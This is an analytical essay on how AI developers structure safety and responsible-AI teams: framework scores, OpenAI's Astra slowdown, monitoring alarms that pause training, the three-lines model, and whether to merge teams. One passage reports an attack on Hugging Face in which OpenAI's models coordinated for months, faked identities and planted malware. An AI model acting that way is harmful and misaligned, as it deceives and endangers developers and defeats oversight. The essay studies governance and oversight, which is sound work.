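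The two kinds of review come closest together at Google, where new models of every sort go to the Launch Review forum. The same people could in principle see a model's bias and biology results on the same day. The old Responsible Innovation team's review of Imagen had practical force, but who took over that power after 2024 is less clear.

Under Meta's 2025 plan for automated questionnaires, whether a release is stopped depends partly on the software's rules, and the people who write those rules have more influence over launches than most reviewers do. The most useful things to learn about Meta's process are who can change a rule and whether a product manager can edit an answer and resubmit the form until it passes. Anthropic has not published a release procedure for bias.

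The difference is easy to overstate because product harms often fall under existing law. A company lawyer who thinks a hiring tool breaks discrimination law can probably stop it easily, whatever formal powers the ethics team has. Few laws give a lawyer such clear grounds for holding back a model that is unusually good at chemistry, which may be partly why companies wrote special procedures for severe risks. Neither the lawyers nor these procedures would stop a launch over a product harm that is legal, such as a chatbot giving women slightly more cautious career advice.

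### How outsiders scored the frameworks

The December 2025 evaluation by Stelling and colleagues is the best available comparison of what companies have written down about these checks. They scored each company on each criterion, using seven values from 0 to 100%. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the subject, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means its approach is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may consider" it. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

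The evaluation has no score between 25% and 50%, so two careful readers who differ by that one step will be 25 points apart. A gap of one step between two companies therefore means little. The evaluation also measures whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well even if everyone on its committee had a bonus that depended on the launch.

These are the results that bear most directly on the power to stop a release:

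| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 25% | 50% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% (Nvidia) |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less | 90% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

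OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% on another criterion, reporting risks to senior management and the board. Both described test results and safeguards in formal reports. Anthropic sent its decisions to the board and the trust, while OpenAI's reports went first to the advisory group.

None of the five companies had described a central risk function, which would coordinate all of a company's AI risk work. Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI and a separate process for frontier models. A bank regulator would want someone in charge of both, but the work can still get done without such a person. The lack of one becomes a problem when no team is responsible for a harm, or when one team's remedy makes another team's problem worse.

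OpenAI's zero for internal audit is more serious, because it weakens the company's best score. A board committee can review only what it hears about, and internal auditors could tell it whether the Capabilities Reports were complete and whether anyone had launched a model without one. Microsoft, by contrast, subjects its framework to independent internal audit but describes little board oversight for the auditors to inform. It also does not make clear whether the auditors examine the risks or only check whether staff followed the procedure.

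OpenAI's score of 50% for challenge seems generous for a committee that management appoints and can bypass. Stelling and colleagues mention the power to bypass it in their explanation of the score. The score is defensible as a comparison, since seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less, but it shouldn't persuade a director that the committee can win an argument with the chief executive.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to this subject because governance counts for only a quarter of the score. Microsoft scored 18% overall, behind Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. On governance alone, Microsoft scored 25%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

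Several of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all revised their frameworks in 2026. The scores for those three companies show where they stood in 2025, and each point needs checking against the current text. Meta's scores also need checking against its newest framework.

OpenAI's scores are less out of date, since it was still applying the same Preparedness Framework in August 2026. However, OpenAI (2026) supplemented it on May 28 with the Frontier Governance Framework, and called the older document its foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether risk staff follow it. These reviews are a step toward internal audit but don't amount to it, because a legal department also defends the company. Material changes to the new framework go to the Safety and Security Committee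 and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for European purposes. The Head of Preparedness is among those who may propose changes. The person holding that post moved to other work two months after the framework was published.

In November OpenAI also brought in four outside organizations, including METR, to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for resolving disputes with them. Assessors like these could catch an incomplete report, so that an internal auditor wouldn't have to. They would have the power to stop a release only if it required their agreement.

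### Who slowed down Astra?

OpenAI's decision to hold back its Astra model in August 2026 is a good test of the procedure. On the night of August 6, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

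This was separate from the two-week pause in training that followed the Hugging Face attack. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Astra had no part in the attack, but some of its training stopped too, so the two events overlap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave both events as reasons for slowing down and said the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

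The steps in the framework can be set against what is public about each of them.

| Step | What is known about Astra |
|---|---|
| Assess | Internal tests and expert assessments; no names |
| Recommend | No public mention of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide | "We"; under the framework, the chief executive or a designee |
| Overrule | No sign that the board reversed anything |
| Inform the board | Not public |

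None of OpenAI's three posts identifies who made the decision, as TNW also noted in August. The person most closely linked to it is Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who briefed reporters on the pause, as Forlini reports. The briefing is weak evidence that he made the decision, but it does suggest that he was not opposing the slowdown.

It is not even clear who leads the committee. Sandhini Agarwal became chair in about February 2025, so a one-year term would have ended months before the slowdown. The posts about Astra do not mention a successor. If the committee did make a recommendation on August 6, the person who signed it would be the best person to ask how the process worked.

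The framework also left more to judgment at the Critical level than at any other. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI had described its security measures in detail for models with High capability but not for Critical ones. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold, and in 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. As of August 18, it had not yet made the update. Whoever made the decision therefore had to work out what a Critical model required while the model was already in training.

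That makes it hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. The pause was only partial, since work on Astra that met the new security rules continued. On August 7, OpenAI had also said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, which is a lower bar than finding that it had. A partial pause could be enough if the remaining work was properly protected. To check that, an auditor would look in the Safeguards Report, if there was one by then.

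The slowdown is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop expensive work, but much weaker evidence that safety staff can. Forlini calls it the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and OpenAI acknowledges great cost and delays to its research. As far as anyone outside knows, the research leaders agreed with the decision, so it did little to test whether safety staff could overrule them. A case in which safety staff held up a model against the wishes of the head of research would be far stronger evidence.

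One rule from that August does give staff below the top some power to stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is different for a release, which goes ahead if the Safety Advisory Group says nothing. The rule applies to activities such as training runs and tests, so it would not hold back a finished model. OpenAI has not explained whose view prevails if the researchers are sure the alarm is false and the security staff are not. The log of these alerts would show how often one led to a pause and how long each pause lasted.

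An auditor should ask the same questions about the August 28 restart as about the stop, because whoever can end a pause controls how effective it is. For each date, the auditor should request the advisory group's recommendation and ask who accepted or rejected it and when the board committee first heard about the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

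## Judging priority from where teams sit

A reader who has traced two reporting lines will probably want to compare them. If a company's biology testers sit two levels below the chief executive and its fairness auditors sit five levels below, it is natural to conclude that the company cares more about biological weapons than about bias. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Companies place the work they value close to the people who make decisions.
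2. At this company, the team for one risk sits closer to those people than the team for another risk.
3. Therefore the company gives priority to the risk whose team sits closer.

The conclusion does not follow as worded. If valued work always sits close to the top, then work far from the top can't be valued much, but a team might be close to the top for some other reason. The argument holds only if a team's place depends almost entirely on how much the company values its work.

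Judging a team's priority by where it sits has some basis, because teams far from the main business do seem to have less influence. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on ethics at technology companies and observed industry workshops and training programs. A policy brief on the same study from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes responsible-AI teams cut off from the rest of a large company, so that their work never became part of its main business. With little support from senior leaders, the staff had to rely on persuasion and diplomacy to get engineers and product managers to listen. But a company can value a team's work and still get little from it because it placed the team badly, so weak influence is poor evidence of what the company wanted.

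### Other reasons a team sits where it does

Legal pressure can raise a team's position in a company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible-AI practitioners. Four compared how practitioners rank concerns, and privacy came first in all four, which fits the strength of existing privacy law. Practitioners also told researchers that the threat of regulation helped them get money and support, especially at companies that already had strong legal departments. So if a fairness team moves under the general counsel after a new discrimination law, the move may reflect only the change in the law.

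If a company takes a risk seriously because it fears a fine, that risk counts as a priority when predicting what the company will do at its next launch, but not when predicting what it would do if the law were repealed.

Skills and data also affect where a team sits. An alignment researcher needs large unreleased models to experiment on, and those are in the research division. A bias auditor needs real job applications, which the developer may not have. Deng and colleagues point out that the sensitive data may belong to another company that built its product on the developer's model. Moving the auditor into the research division would not provide that data. When Google moved responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind in 2024, Pichai said the move would give them access to where engineers build the models. That reason is little evidence of how Google ranked bias against other risks.

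Where teams sit also depends partly on history. Microsoft's responsible-AI program had a place in the company years before Microsoft wrote a frontier framework, and few companies reorganize completely each time they add a specialty.

These other causes weaken the argument but don't refute it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that companies that put biology first place the biology team closer to the top 70% of the time, and that companies that put bias first also place the biology team closer to the top 50% of the time, for reasons of skill and history. A reader who starts out undecided and then learns that the biology team sits closer to the top should raise the probability that the company puts biology first from 50% to only 58% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5)).

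It can also be hard to tell which team is closer. The Google responsibility team that moved to global affairs in 2026 handled both kinds of risk, so its place on the organization chart does not show which kind Google puts first. The move was not clearly up or down either, because it took the team away from the people who build the models and toward the people who deal with governments. DIGITIMES reports concern inside Google that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models, but the team may now find it easier to reach executives who care about regulators.

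Even where the ranking is clear, "priority" has at least two meanings. A team can have priority because it gets attention and money, or because its view prevails when a test result conflicts with a launch date. Being close to research leadership helps a team get attention but can weaken its position in a conflict. According to TNW, after OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, critics objected that such a team has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

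Even when a company closes a responsible-AI team, its work in that area can still grow. When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, it said its overall investment in responsible AI was rising.

### Three explanations for the breakups

People read priorities into the closures as well as the charts. Three explanations are common, and each makes predictions that the record can test.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
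|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk displaced fairness | Frontier safety teams grew as ethics teams at the same company shrank, and posts or money moved between them |
| Commercial pressure removes any team that slows a release | Teams of both kinds closed, close to big launches, and those with the most power to delay went first |
| Risk work matured and moved into product groups | Staff and duties survived each closure, and the number of reviews and tests kept rising |

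The displacement explanation fits the record least well, because developers broke up both kinds of team. OpenAI closed Superalignment and lost about half of its AGI safety staff, according to a former employee who spoke to Fortune. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that the company had lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems within weeks of each other. These losses would be surprising if work on catastrophic risk had been winning a competition for resources inside OpenAI.

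The dates don't fit well either. The first team breakups at Google and Meta came before anyone had proposed a frontier safety framework, and Microsoft's came almost two years before the company published one. At Google and Meta, most of the staff who moved went to a product group or to trust and safety, not to frontier safety.

Displacement could still happen inside a mixed team such as Google's. A manager there can move a tester from testing for bias to testing for biological risks without outsiders noticing, because the change would appear in timesheets but not on an organization chart.

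Research on the wider distraction argument offers little support for displacement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, citing the California laws on deepfakes and the Biden administration's executive order on AI as signs that politicians kept working on present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about human extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. These findings concern politicians and the public. They leave open whether one kind of work displaces the other within companies, where a salary spent on one post can't fund another.

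*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on ethics and bias in generative AI makes up a far larger share of universities' research impact, measured by citations, than of companies'. Other research may have displaced this work at companies, but a company may also never have done much of it, or may have done it and kept the results private for fear of lawsuits. Only figures for the same company over several years could show one subject pushing out another.

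The same analysis also found that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be fixed before release, and less as a statistical problem that arises in use. If so, some fairness work has changed in meaning and moved to the people who train the models. They might do it well and still miss a great deal. For example, testing whether a chatbot speaks respectfully to women would not reveal that a hiring tool built on it marks applicants down for gaps in employment.

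### Pressure to release, or work that grew up

The best direct evidence is for commercial pressure. A Microsoft vice president was recorded telling the Ethics and Society team that pressure to ship OpenAI's models was the reason for moving its staff. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that Google workers in the same period said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) had already described Silicon Valley ethics staff who had to argue for steps that could slow or stop a launch, among colleagues who thought the market could settle ethical questions.

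Frontier safety staff have made the same complaint, most famously Jan Leike when he left OpenAI. By 2026 the company was preparing to go public, and TNW reports that Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. OpenAI described the change to Preparedness that summer as streamlining.

The prediction about which teams go first is much less accurate. Most of the closed teams had little power to delay anything. Ethics and Society could not stop Bing Image Creator, Superalignment studied models that did not exist yet, and AGI Readiness gave advice. Closing them saved salaries and computer chips, but is very unlikely to have brought a launch forward by even a week. Google's Responsible Innovation team is a partial exception because its review helped hold back an image generator, but Google did not break up the team until more than a year later.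 And in August 2026, with a share sale ahead, OpenAI slowed work on Astra at what it called great cost.

A modified version fits better, namely that companies under pressure cut work that does not help the next release, whichever risk it addresses and whether or not it slows anything down. That would also explain why OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, which was not risk work.

Technology companies reorganize teams of every sort, including Sora, Google's Brain and Meta's Llama group. Showing that risk teams fare worse than others would require comparing how long they last with how long product and research teams of the same size last, but companies keep the necessary personnel records private. Without that comparison, "commercial pressure" is less informative than it sounds, because it can explain almost any closure at a company in a hurry.

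Much of what happened next fits the view that risk work matured. Google was doing more and more reviews before it broke up the review team, and nearly all the reviewers stayed together. OpenAI's Preparedness specialists also appear to have kept their jobs. TNW points out that many security organizations have moved their specialists into engineering groups in the same way and called it an improvement.

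This explanation fits other cases badly. Outsiders still cannot tell who took over the work of Meta's Responsible Innovation team, or who took over helping with early designs from Ethics and Society. Superalignment's research was far from ready to become routine. Google's 2026 move also went in the opposite direction from the one expected under this explanation, since mature risk work should have moved toward the developers.

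The breakup of both kinds of team is strong evidence against displacement as a general explanation, but it can't decide between commercial pressure and maturation, because both predict it. Telling them apart requires looking at what happened to each duty. On the current evidence, commercial pressure probably explains when many of the closures happened, and maturation explains where a good part of the work went. The duties that nobody took over are the best evidence that developers sometimes cited maturation when it wasn't the real reason.

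### What practitioners told researchers

The closures are a few famous cases at large companies. An August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues gives a much wider view of the responsible-AI side. They looked for peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to August 2025 in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise studied people who work on AI in industry. They left out papers that only proposed a tool, and studies confined to academics, public-sector developers or users.

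The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew. They then ran keyword searches in four computer science databases and in specialist ones such as PubMed, where they checked only the first 300 results for each query. After that, they followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Two reviewers annotated every paper and sorted the findings into themes, which the whole group revised. They did not use generative AI for any of the reading.

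Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three formally observed people at work and two were controlled experiments, so the evidence is mostly what staff say about their own jobs.

More than 120 of the studies report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams described themselves as severely understaffed, with too few designers and policy specialists, and the people in those posts had little job security. Companies assigned software engineers and data scientists to model building first, which left few for fairness testing. Middle and senior managers with responsible-AI duties often spent their hiring budgets on product and model development instead.

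The product or model team set the deadlines, so reviewers had to fit their work into whatever time was left. In two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said this limited them to surface-level checks for bias. Leaders often resisted reviews that would cost money or delay a launch. Many practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, and some said colleagues avoided it because other jobs came with more resources.

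Responsible-AI practices also improved. In studies from before 2022, fairness testing was usually improvised, often by one determined person or after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established testing procedures, and at some companies good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance targets. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so it is a weak measure of change. Vaast provided a better test by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also saw a shift toward treating AI ethics as important.

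Five of the nine reviewers, including the first two, work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that met their own criteria for inclusion. They were partly assessing their own field and, in several cases, the industry that employs them. An employer's influence would be more likely to soften criticism than sharpen it, so the findings on staff and deadlines are somewhat more credible, and the findings on progress call for more caution. At least one figure is unreliable, because the reviewers put the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another.

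A bigger worry is that almost any support team will say it needs more people and more time. More interview studies would not remove that bias. Staffing records would help, and so would a comparison with another group that has to approve launches, such as information security.

The findings still help in judging the three explanations. They include both better procedures, which maturation predicts, and thin staffing under product deadlines, which commercial pressure predicts, so the two processes seem to have gone on together. Displacement again fits poorly, because the managers in these studies diverted posts to products and models, usually to hire another engineer instead of a fairness auditor.

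But the review covers only responsible AI, so it can't be used on its own to compare that work with frontier safety. Most of the studies look at older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind because there is so little of it. The review finds that fairness teams are short of staff, but frontier safety teams may be short of resources too, since OpenAI staff reportedly had only nine days to test GPT-4o. A fair comparison requires asking both kinds of team the same questions.

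### Scoring two risks at an invented developer

Here is one way to do it. The developer and all its figures are invented. The reader scores bias and biological misuse from 0 to 4 on four measures:

- **Levels below the chief executive.** A team whose head reports directly to the chief executive gets 4, and each further level costs a point.
- **Stop authority.** A team with no role in releases gets 0, one that may comment gets 1, and one that the company must consult gets 2. A team that can refuse a release gets 3 if an executive can overrule it and 4 if only the board can.
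- **Full-time staff.** Up to 9 people earn 1 point, 10 to 24 earn 2, 25 to 49 earn 3, and 50 or more earn 4.
- **Releases delayed in the past year.** Each delay that followed from the team's findings earns a point, up to 4.

| Measure | Bias | Score | Biological misuse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels below the chief executive | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stop authority | May comment | 1 | Can refuse; chief executive can overrule | 3 |
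| Full-time staff | 60 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Releases delayed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The bias team has delayed three releases even though it can only comment, perhaps because a product manager accepted its advice or a lawyer backed it up. The next step is to decide how much weight to give the team's formal authority and how much to give its record of delaying releases.

| Weight on levels, authority, staff and delays | Bias | Biological misuse |
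|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 35%, 35%, 15%, 15% | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| 15%, 15%, 35%, 35% | 2.75 | 1.95 |

With equal weights, the two risks tie. The developer appears to put bias first whenever staff and delays together carry more than half the weight, and biological misuse first when rank and formal power do. Only the weights differ between the rows, so anyone who publishes a ranking like this should publish the weights too, and preferably choose them before seeing the data.

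The choice of units can also flip the ranking, though less visibly. Suppose the bias team reviewed 300 releases and delayed three, or 1%, while the biology team tested four models and delayed one, or 25%. If a rate under 5% earns 1 point and a rate of 20% or more earns 4, the weights in the bottom row now give bias 2.05 and biological misuse 3.00, which reverses the ranking again.

Staff numbers can also mislead, because a team's size partly reflects the size of its job. A team of 60 may be too small to review 300 products, even if 12 people are plenty for four models.

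Some of these measures are also much easier to fake than others. An executive can change a reporting line in an afternoon, and a company can grant a power to refuse while making sure nobody ever uses it. Deng and colleagues warn of such symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up roles, committees and reviews that satisfy a regulator but barely affect its products. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on how companies built up personnel departments in response to discrimination law without always changing how they treated workers.

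Headcount is a little harder to invent, but companies can easily inflate it by including people who work on responsible AI only part of the time. Microsoft counted nearly 350 people in 2023, almost three times the 129 who worked on it full-time.

Launch delays are the hardest sign of priority to fake because they cost money and leave dated records outside the risk team. Customers, sales staff and engineers know when a launch date moves. A company could still set an early date it never meant to keep, or blame safety tests for a model that was late anyway. An auditor can check for this by confirming that the risk team reported its finding before the date moved and that engineers then changed something in response.

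Even an actual count of delays can mislead. A team that catches problems during design may never need to delay a launch, and a biology team may go a year without a worrying result. It is fairer to check what followed each bad result. If the bias team reported 30 serious problems and three led to a delay, the rate is 10%. If the biology team reported one and it led to a delay, the rate is 100%, but a single case is far too little evidence for a ranking, so the auditor needs several years of records.

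Those records should include every release that went ahead over a team's written objection. Auditors should ask for these entries specifically, because a company has good reasons to publicize its delays but none to publicize the releases its own teams objected to.

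## Choosing between separate, merged and embedded teams

A list of overruled objections can also help a board reorganize its risk teams. If most of the objections were overruled in one product group, its reviewers may need a manager outside the group. If most came too late to change the design, the reviewers may need to work more closely with the developers. It is hard for one structure to do both, so any structure will leave some failures more likely.

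"Merging" can mean putting responsible-AI and frontier safety staff under one head, or putting risk staff under the people who build the models. Google's responsibility team already combined responsible-AI and frontier safety work when it moved away from the developers in 2026. OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive but, as far as outsiders know, did not join them to its ethics work.

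### Four designs

Developers usually start with separate teams under separate heads, and the best argument for this is expertise. A manager who has run uplift trials can spot a weak one, and a manager who knows discrimination law can tell which gap in error rates would matter in court. Each head also defends a separate budget, so an emergency on one side can't use up the other side's money. This arrangement needs a written division of risks and a senior manager with time to settle disputes. It usually fails when neither team is clearly responsible for a harm, and the first visible sign is that each team's policy refers readers to the other's.

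One head over both teams can quickly decide which team handles such a harm. The head can also move testers to whichever risk looks worse, and notice when a remedy for one harm aggravates another. This works if the head has credibility in both fields and each team has a guaranteed minimum budget. Otherwise, the team whose field the head knows less well tends to shrink gradually and without announcement. A single departure is weak evidence of this, because people leave for many reasons. Better evidence is which posts the company refills, how soon and at what rank.

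A company can also embed its specialists in product and research groups instead of keeping central teams. Embedded specialists can raise problems early. A fairness auditor who sits with the engineers building hiring software can question the use of employment gaps as an input before they train the model on it, when removing it takes only an hour. But someone outside the group has to set the auditor's pay, and the auditor needs a recognized way to take an objection to someone above the group's head. Otherwise, embedded staff gradually adopt the goals of the people around them. The first sign is that they stop writing objections and their progress reports mostly list shipped features.

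The remaining design adds a small central office that hires the embedded specialists, chooses their tests and collects their findings. It offers early access to the work and a view across the company, but it gives each specialist two bosses. The office must see every result and have the power to refuse something. When it lacks that power, product managers gradually take over the specialists and the office is left writing policies. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was in a similar position in its last months. A sign of trouble is that the office doesn't know how many specialists it has or what they found last quarter.

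### OpenAI's case for closeness

Mark Chen's main reason for OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization was that safety staff should have a say in decisions about a model from the start. As Stan explains the argument, they would otherwise serve only as a final check before launch. Chen also told staff that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. Both are good reasons for bringing the teams closer together, but OpenAI could act on them without giving a research executive the power to overrule the testers.

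The main objection came a month later, in the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. TNW argued that "no single team now holds the whole picture". That could matter in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, in which, by TNW's account, OpenAI's models coordinated for months, faked identities and planted malware in a repository that many AI developers rely on. The full danger was that the same models did all of this, which a cyber specialist focused on the malware or an alignment specialist focused on the false identities might miss.

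Yet the attack is weak evidence for the old structure, because OpenAI still had a Preparedness team during those months and the team did not prevent it. Saachi Jain, who oversees the separate research leads, could also get an overall view if she had detailed results from each lead and enough staff to compare them. TNW's point about accountability is stronger, because regulators, reporters and employees could more easily hold a named team responsible for a missed warning than research leads whom the company has not named.

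Closeness also makes staff more dependent on the managers they may need to contradict. After OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They said conduct that had been normal a month earlier, including close work with outside safety experts, now seemed risky because nobody knew what was allowed.

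This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, so it can't establish why OpenAI acted. The letter is better evidence of how the dismissals looked to people doing safety work. Before anyone's job is at stake, a company that embeds its risk staff should write down what they may tell outside evaluators and whom they can consult when unsure.

### Volunteers in 2019

Before companies argued over how to organize responsible-AI teams, many of the people doing the work had no formal role in it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Eleven did the work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone on their initiatives. Volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model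 due for release.

Most of the organizations acted when outsiders forced them to. Some practitioners got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica learned of a problem. Others were heard because they happened to be senior. Work that depends on individuals in this way can end when one person resigns, and some of the interviewees had left their organizations by October 2020.

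A few organizations had begun to build more durable arrangements. According to Rakova and colleagues, it helped to give staff official roles they could adapt as the work changed, and to hold every team accountable for its part of a product's life cycle, with someone checking that it had done what it promised. Interviewees also valued internal review boards and a clear way to escalate problems to management. Some interviewees worked inside product groups and others across several, so the study doesn't favor either position.

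Practitioners embedded in product teams often had to describe their results in the team's usual measures, such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left. None of those would show, for example, that hiring software had stopped rejecting qualified women. An embedded auditor therefore needs a separate measure of success, agreed with someone outside the team.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 small groups redesigned an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to be able to veto an AI system regardless of any other consideration. None of the five developers compared earlier has published a veto that strong. With such a veto, one mistaken employee could permanently stop a useful product.

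The study is now mainly of historical interest. The interviewers found participants partly through other participants, 21 of the 26 worked in the United States, and nobody measured how long each initiative survived, so the findings on what makes the work last are informed opinions. Formal testing has become more common since 2023, according to the review of 161 studies discussed earlier, so the share of volunteers is probably lower today. For any design, the study still suggests asking whether the work would continue if its most committed person left.

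### Three lines, borrowed from banking

Banks have worked on who should check whom for longer than AI developers have. Many use the *three-lines model*, which separates the people who take risks, the people who check them and the auditors who check both. A loan officer who approves a mortgage is in the first line. The risk department, in the second, sets limits and challenges loans that look unsafe. Internal auditors, in the third, test whether the limits work and report to the board, so a chief executive can't simply set aside findings they dislike.

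Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how the model could apply to AI developers.

| Line | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First: takes and manages the risk | Loan officers and traders | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of them |
| Second: advises and challenges | Risk and compliance departments | Risk management, legal and compliance teams |
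| Third: checks the other two | Internal audit | Internal audit, reporting to the board |

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) draws the lines in much the same way and expects a company's audit committee to examine whether they work.

The table does not include responsible-AI or frontier safety teams. Schuett considered putting safety and ethics teams in the second line but advised against it because they rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. That advice predates the first frontier safety frameworks and is now partly outdated, because a team that rates models against a framework's thresholds does something very close to second-line work. The advice is still good for a group that mainly does research.

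The harder problem is that these teams often do both first-line and second-line work. An alignment researcher may design a safeguard, which is first-line work, and then judge whether it is good enough, which is second-line work. A responsible-AI reviewer may help choose a product's design and later assess it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer faces a similar conflict. A company can reduce the conflict without moving anyone to another team by having a different person repeat the final test.

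The model also depends on information that the first line controls. Critics of its use in banks point out that risk staff may see only what the business chooses to show them, and may lack the skill to challenge it. Both problems are probably worse at an AI laboratory, where testers need the developers' help to run an unreleased model and few people outside the research groups understand it. Critics also say that internal auditors at banks often step in too late. An annual audit could also come too late at an AI laboratory, because an AI model can do damage while it is still being tested.

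There is little evidence that the model works, even where it is standard. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and in a 2015 survey three-quarters of the internal auditors who knew it said their organizations followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The better evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 large companies in Germany, managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than other managers did, though the risk itself may have changed less.

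Internal audit is still the part most worth borrowing. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that internal audit could find practices that look good on paper but fail, give directors information that management has not filtered, and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow work down, can be swayed by senior managers, and may not be able to recognize a bad practice. Few developers have promised internal audit, and seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 scored zero for it.

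A board can't use the three lines model to decide whether to merge its work on bias with its work on bioweapons. The model sorts people by their relation to a risk, so each kind of harm would need all three lines.

### Should the two kinds of work merge?

Roytburg and Miller, who measured how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together, want the two fields to unify. They propose tests that cover both sets of concerns, conference tracks that bring technical and social scientists together, and an exchange of methods. For example, fairness auditors could use tools for looking inside a neural network to help find the source of a bias, and alignment researchers could use ethics researchers' ways of involving the public to help decide which human values a model should follow.

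The proposal for shared tests would work well within a company. Suppose a new filter blocks 95% of dangerous chemistry requests but also blocks harmless questions from 2% of native English speakers and 8% of other users. The frontier team would report a success and the responsible-AI team would report a gap of 6 percentage points, perhaps weeks apart and to different managers. If they test the filter together, they might find a setting that blocks 94% of the dangerous requests and cuts the gap to 1 point. Even if no such setting exists, whoever approves the filter can see the gap alongside the share of dangerous requests it blocks.

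Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor a narrower form of cooperation, in which researchers work together on shared problems and the communities can remain distinct. They warn against a neat split such as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", because it leaves problems at the intersection unaddressed and leads each side to reinvent the other's tools. But they also see value in independent lines of inquiry, which could be diluted if they were forced together.

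Companies have reason to keep the specialists in separate teams because the work requires different skills. A good fairness auditor is seldom good at judging a virology trial. The teams also work on different time scales. A responsible-AI team often has to finish its work before a launch next month, while OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years to reach its goal. A manager who evaluated both every quarter would probably favor the audits because they produce results within that time.

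Differences in the evidence available for each risk cause subtler problems. If a head of risk insists on the kind of evidence a fairness audit supplies, the threat of a biological attack will always look unproven. If the head instead ranks risks by their worst possible outcome, wrongful rejections will never reach the top of the list, however many there are.

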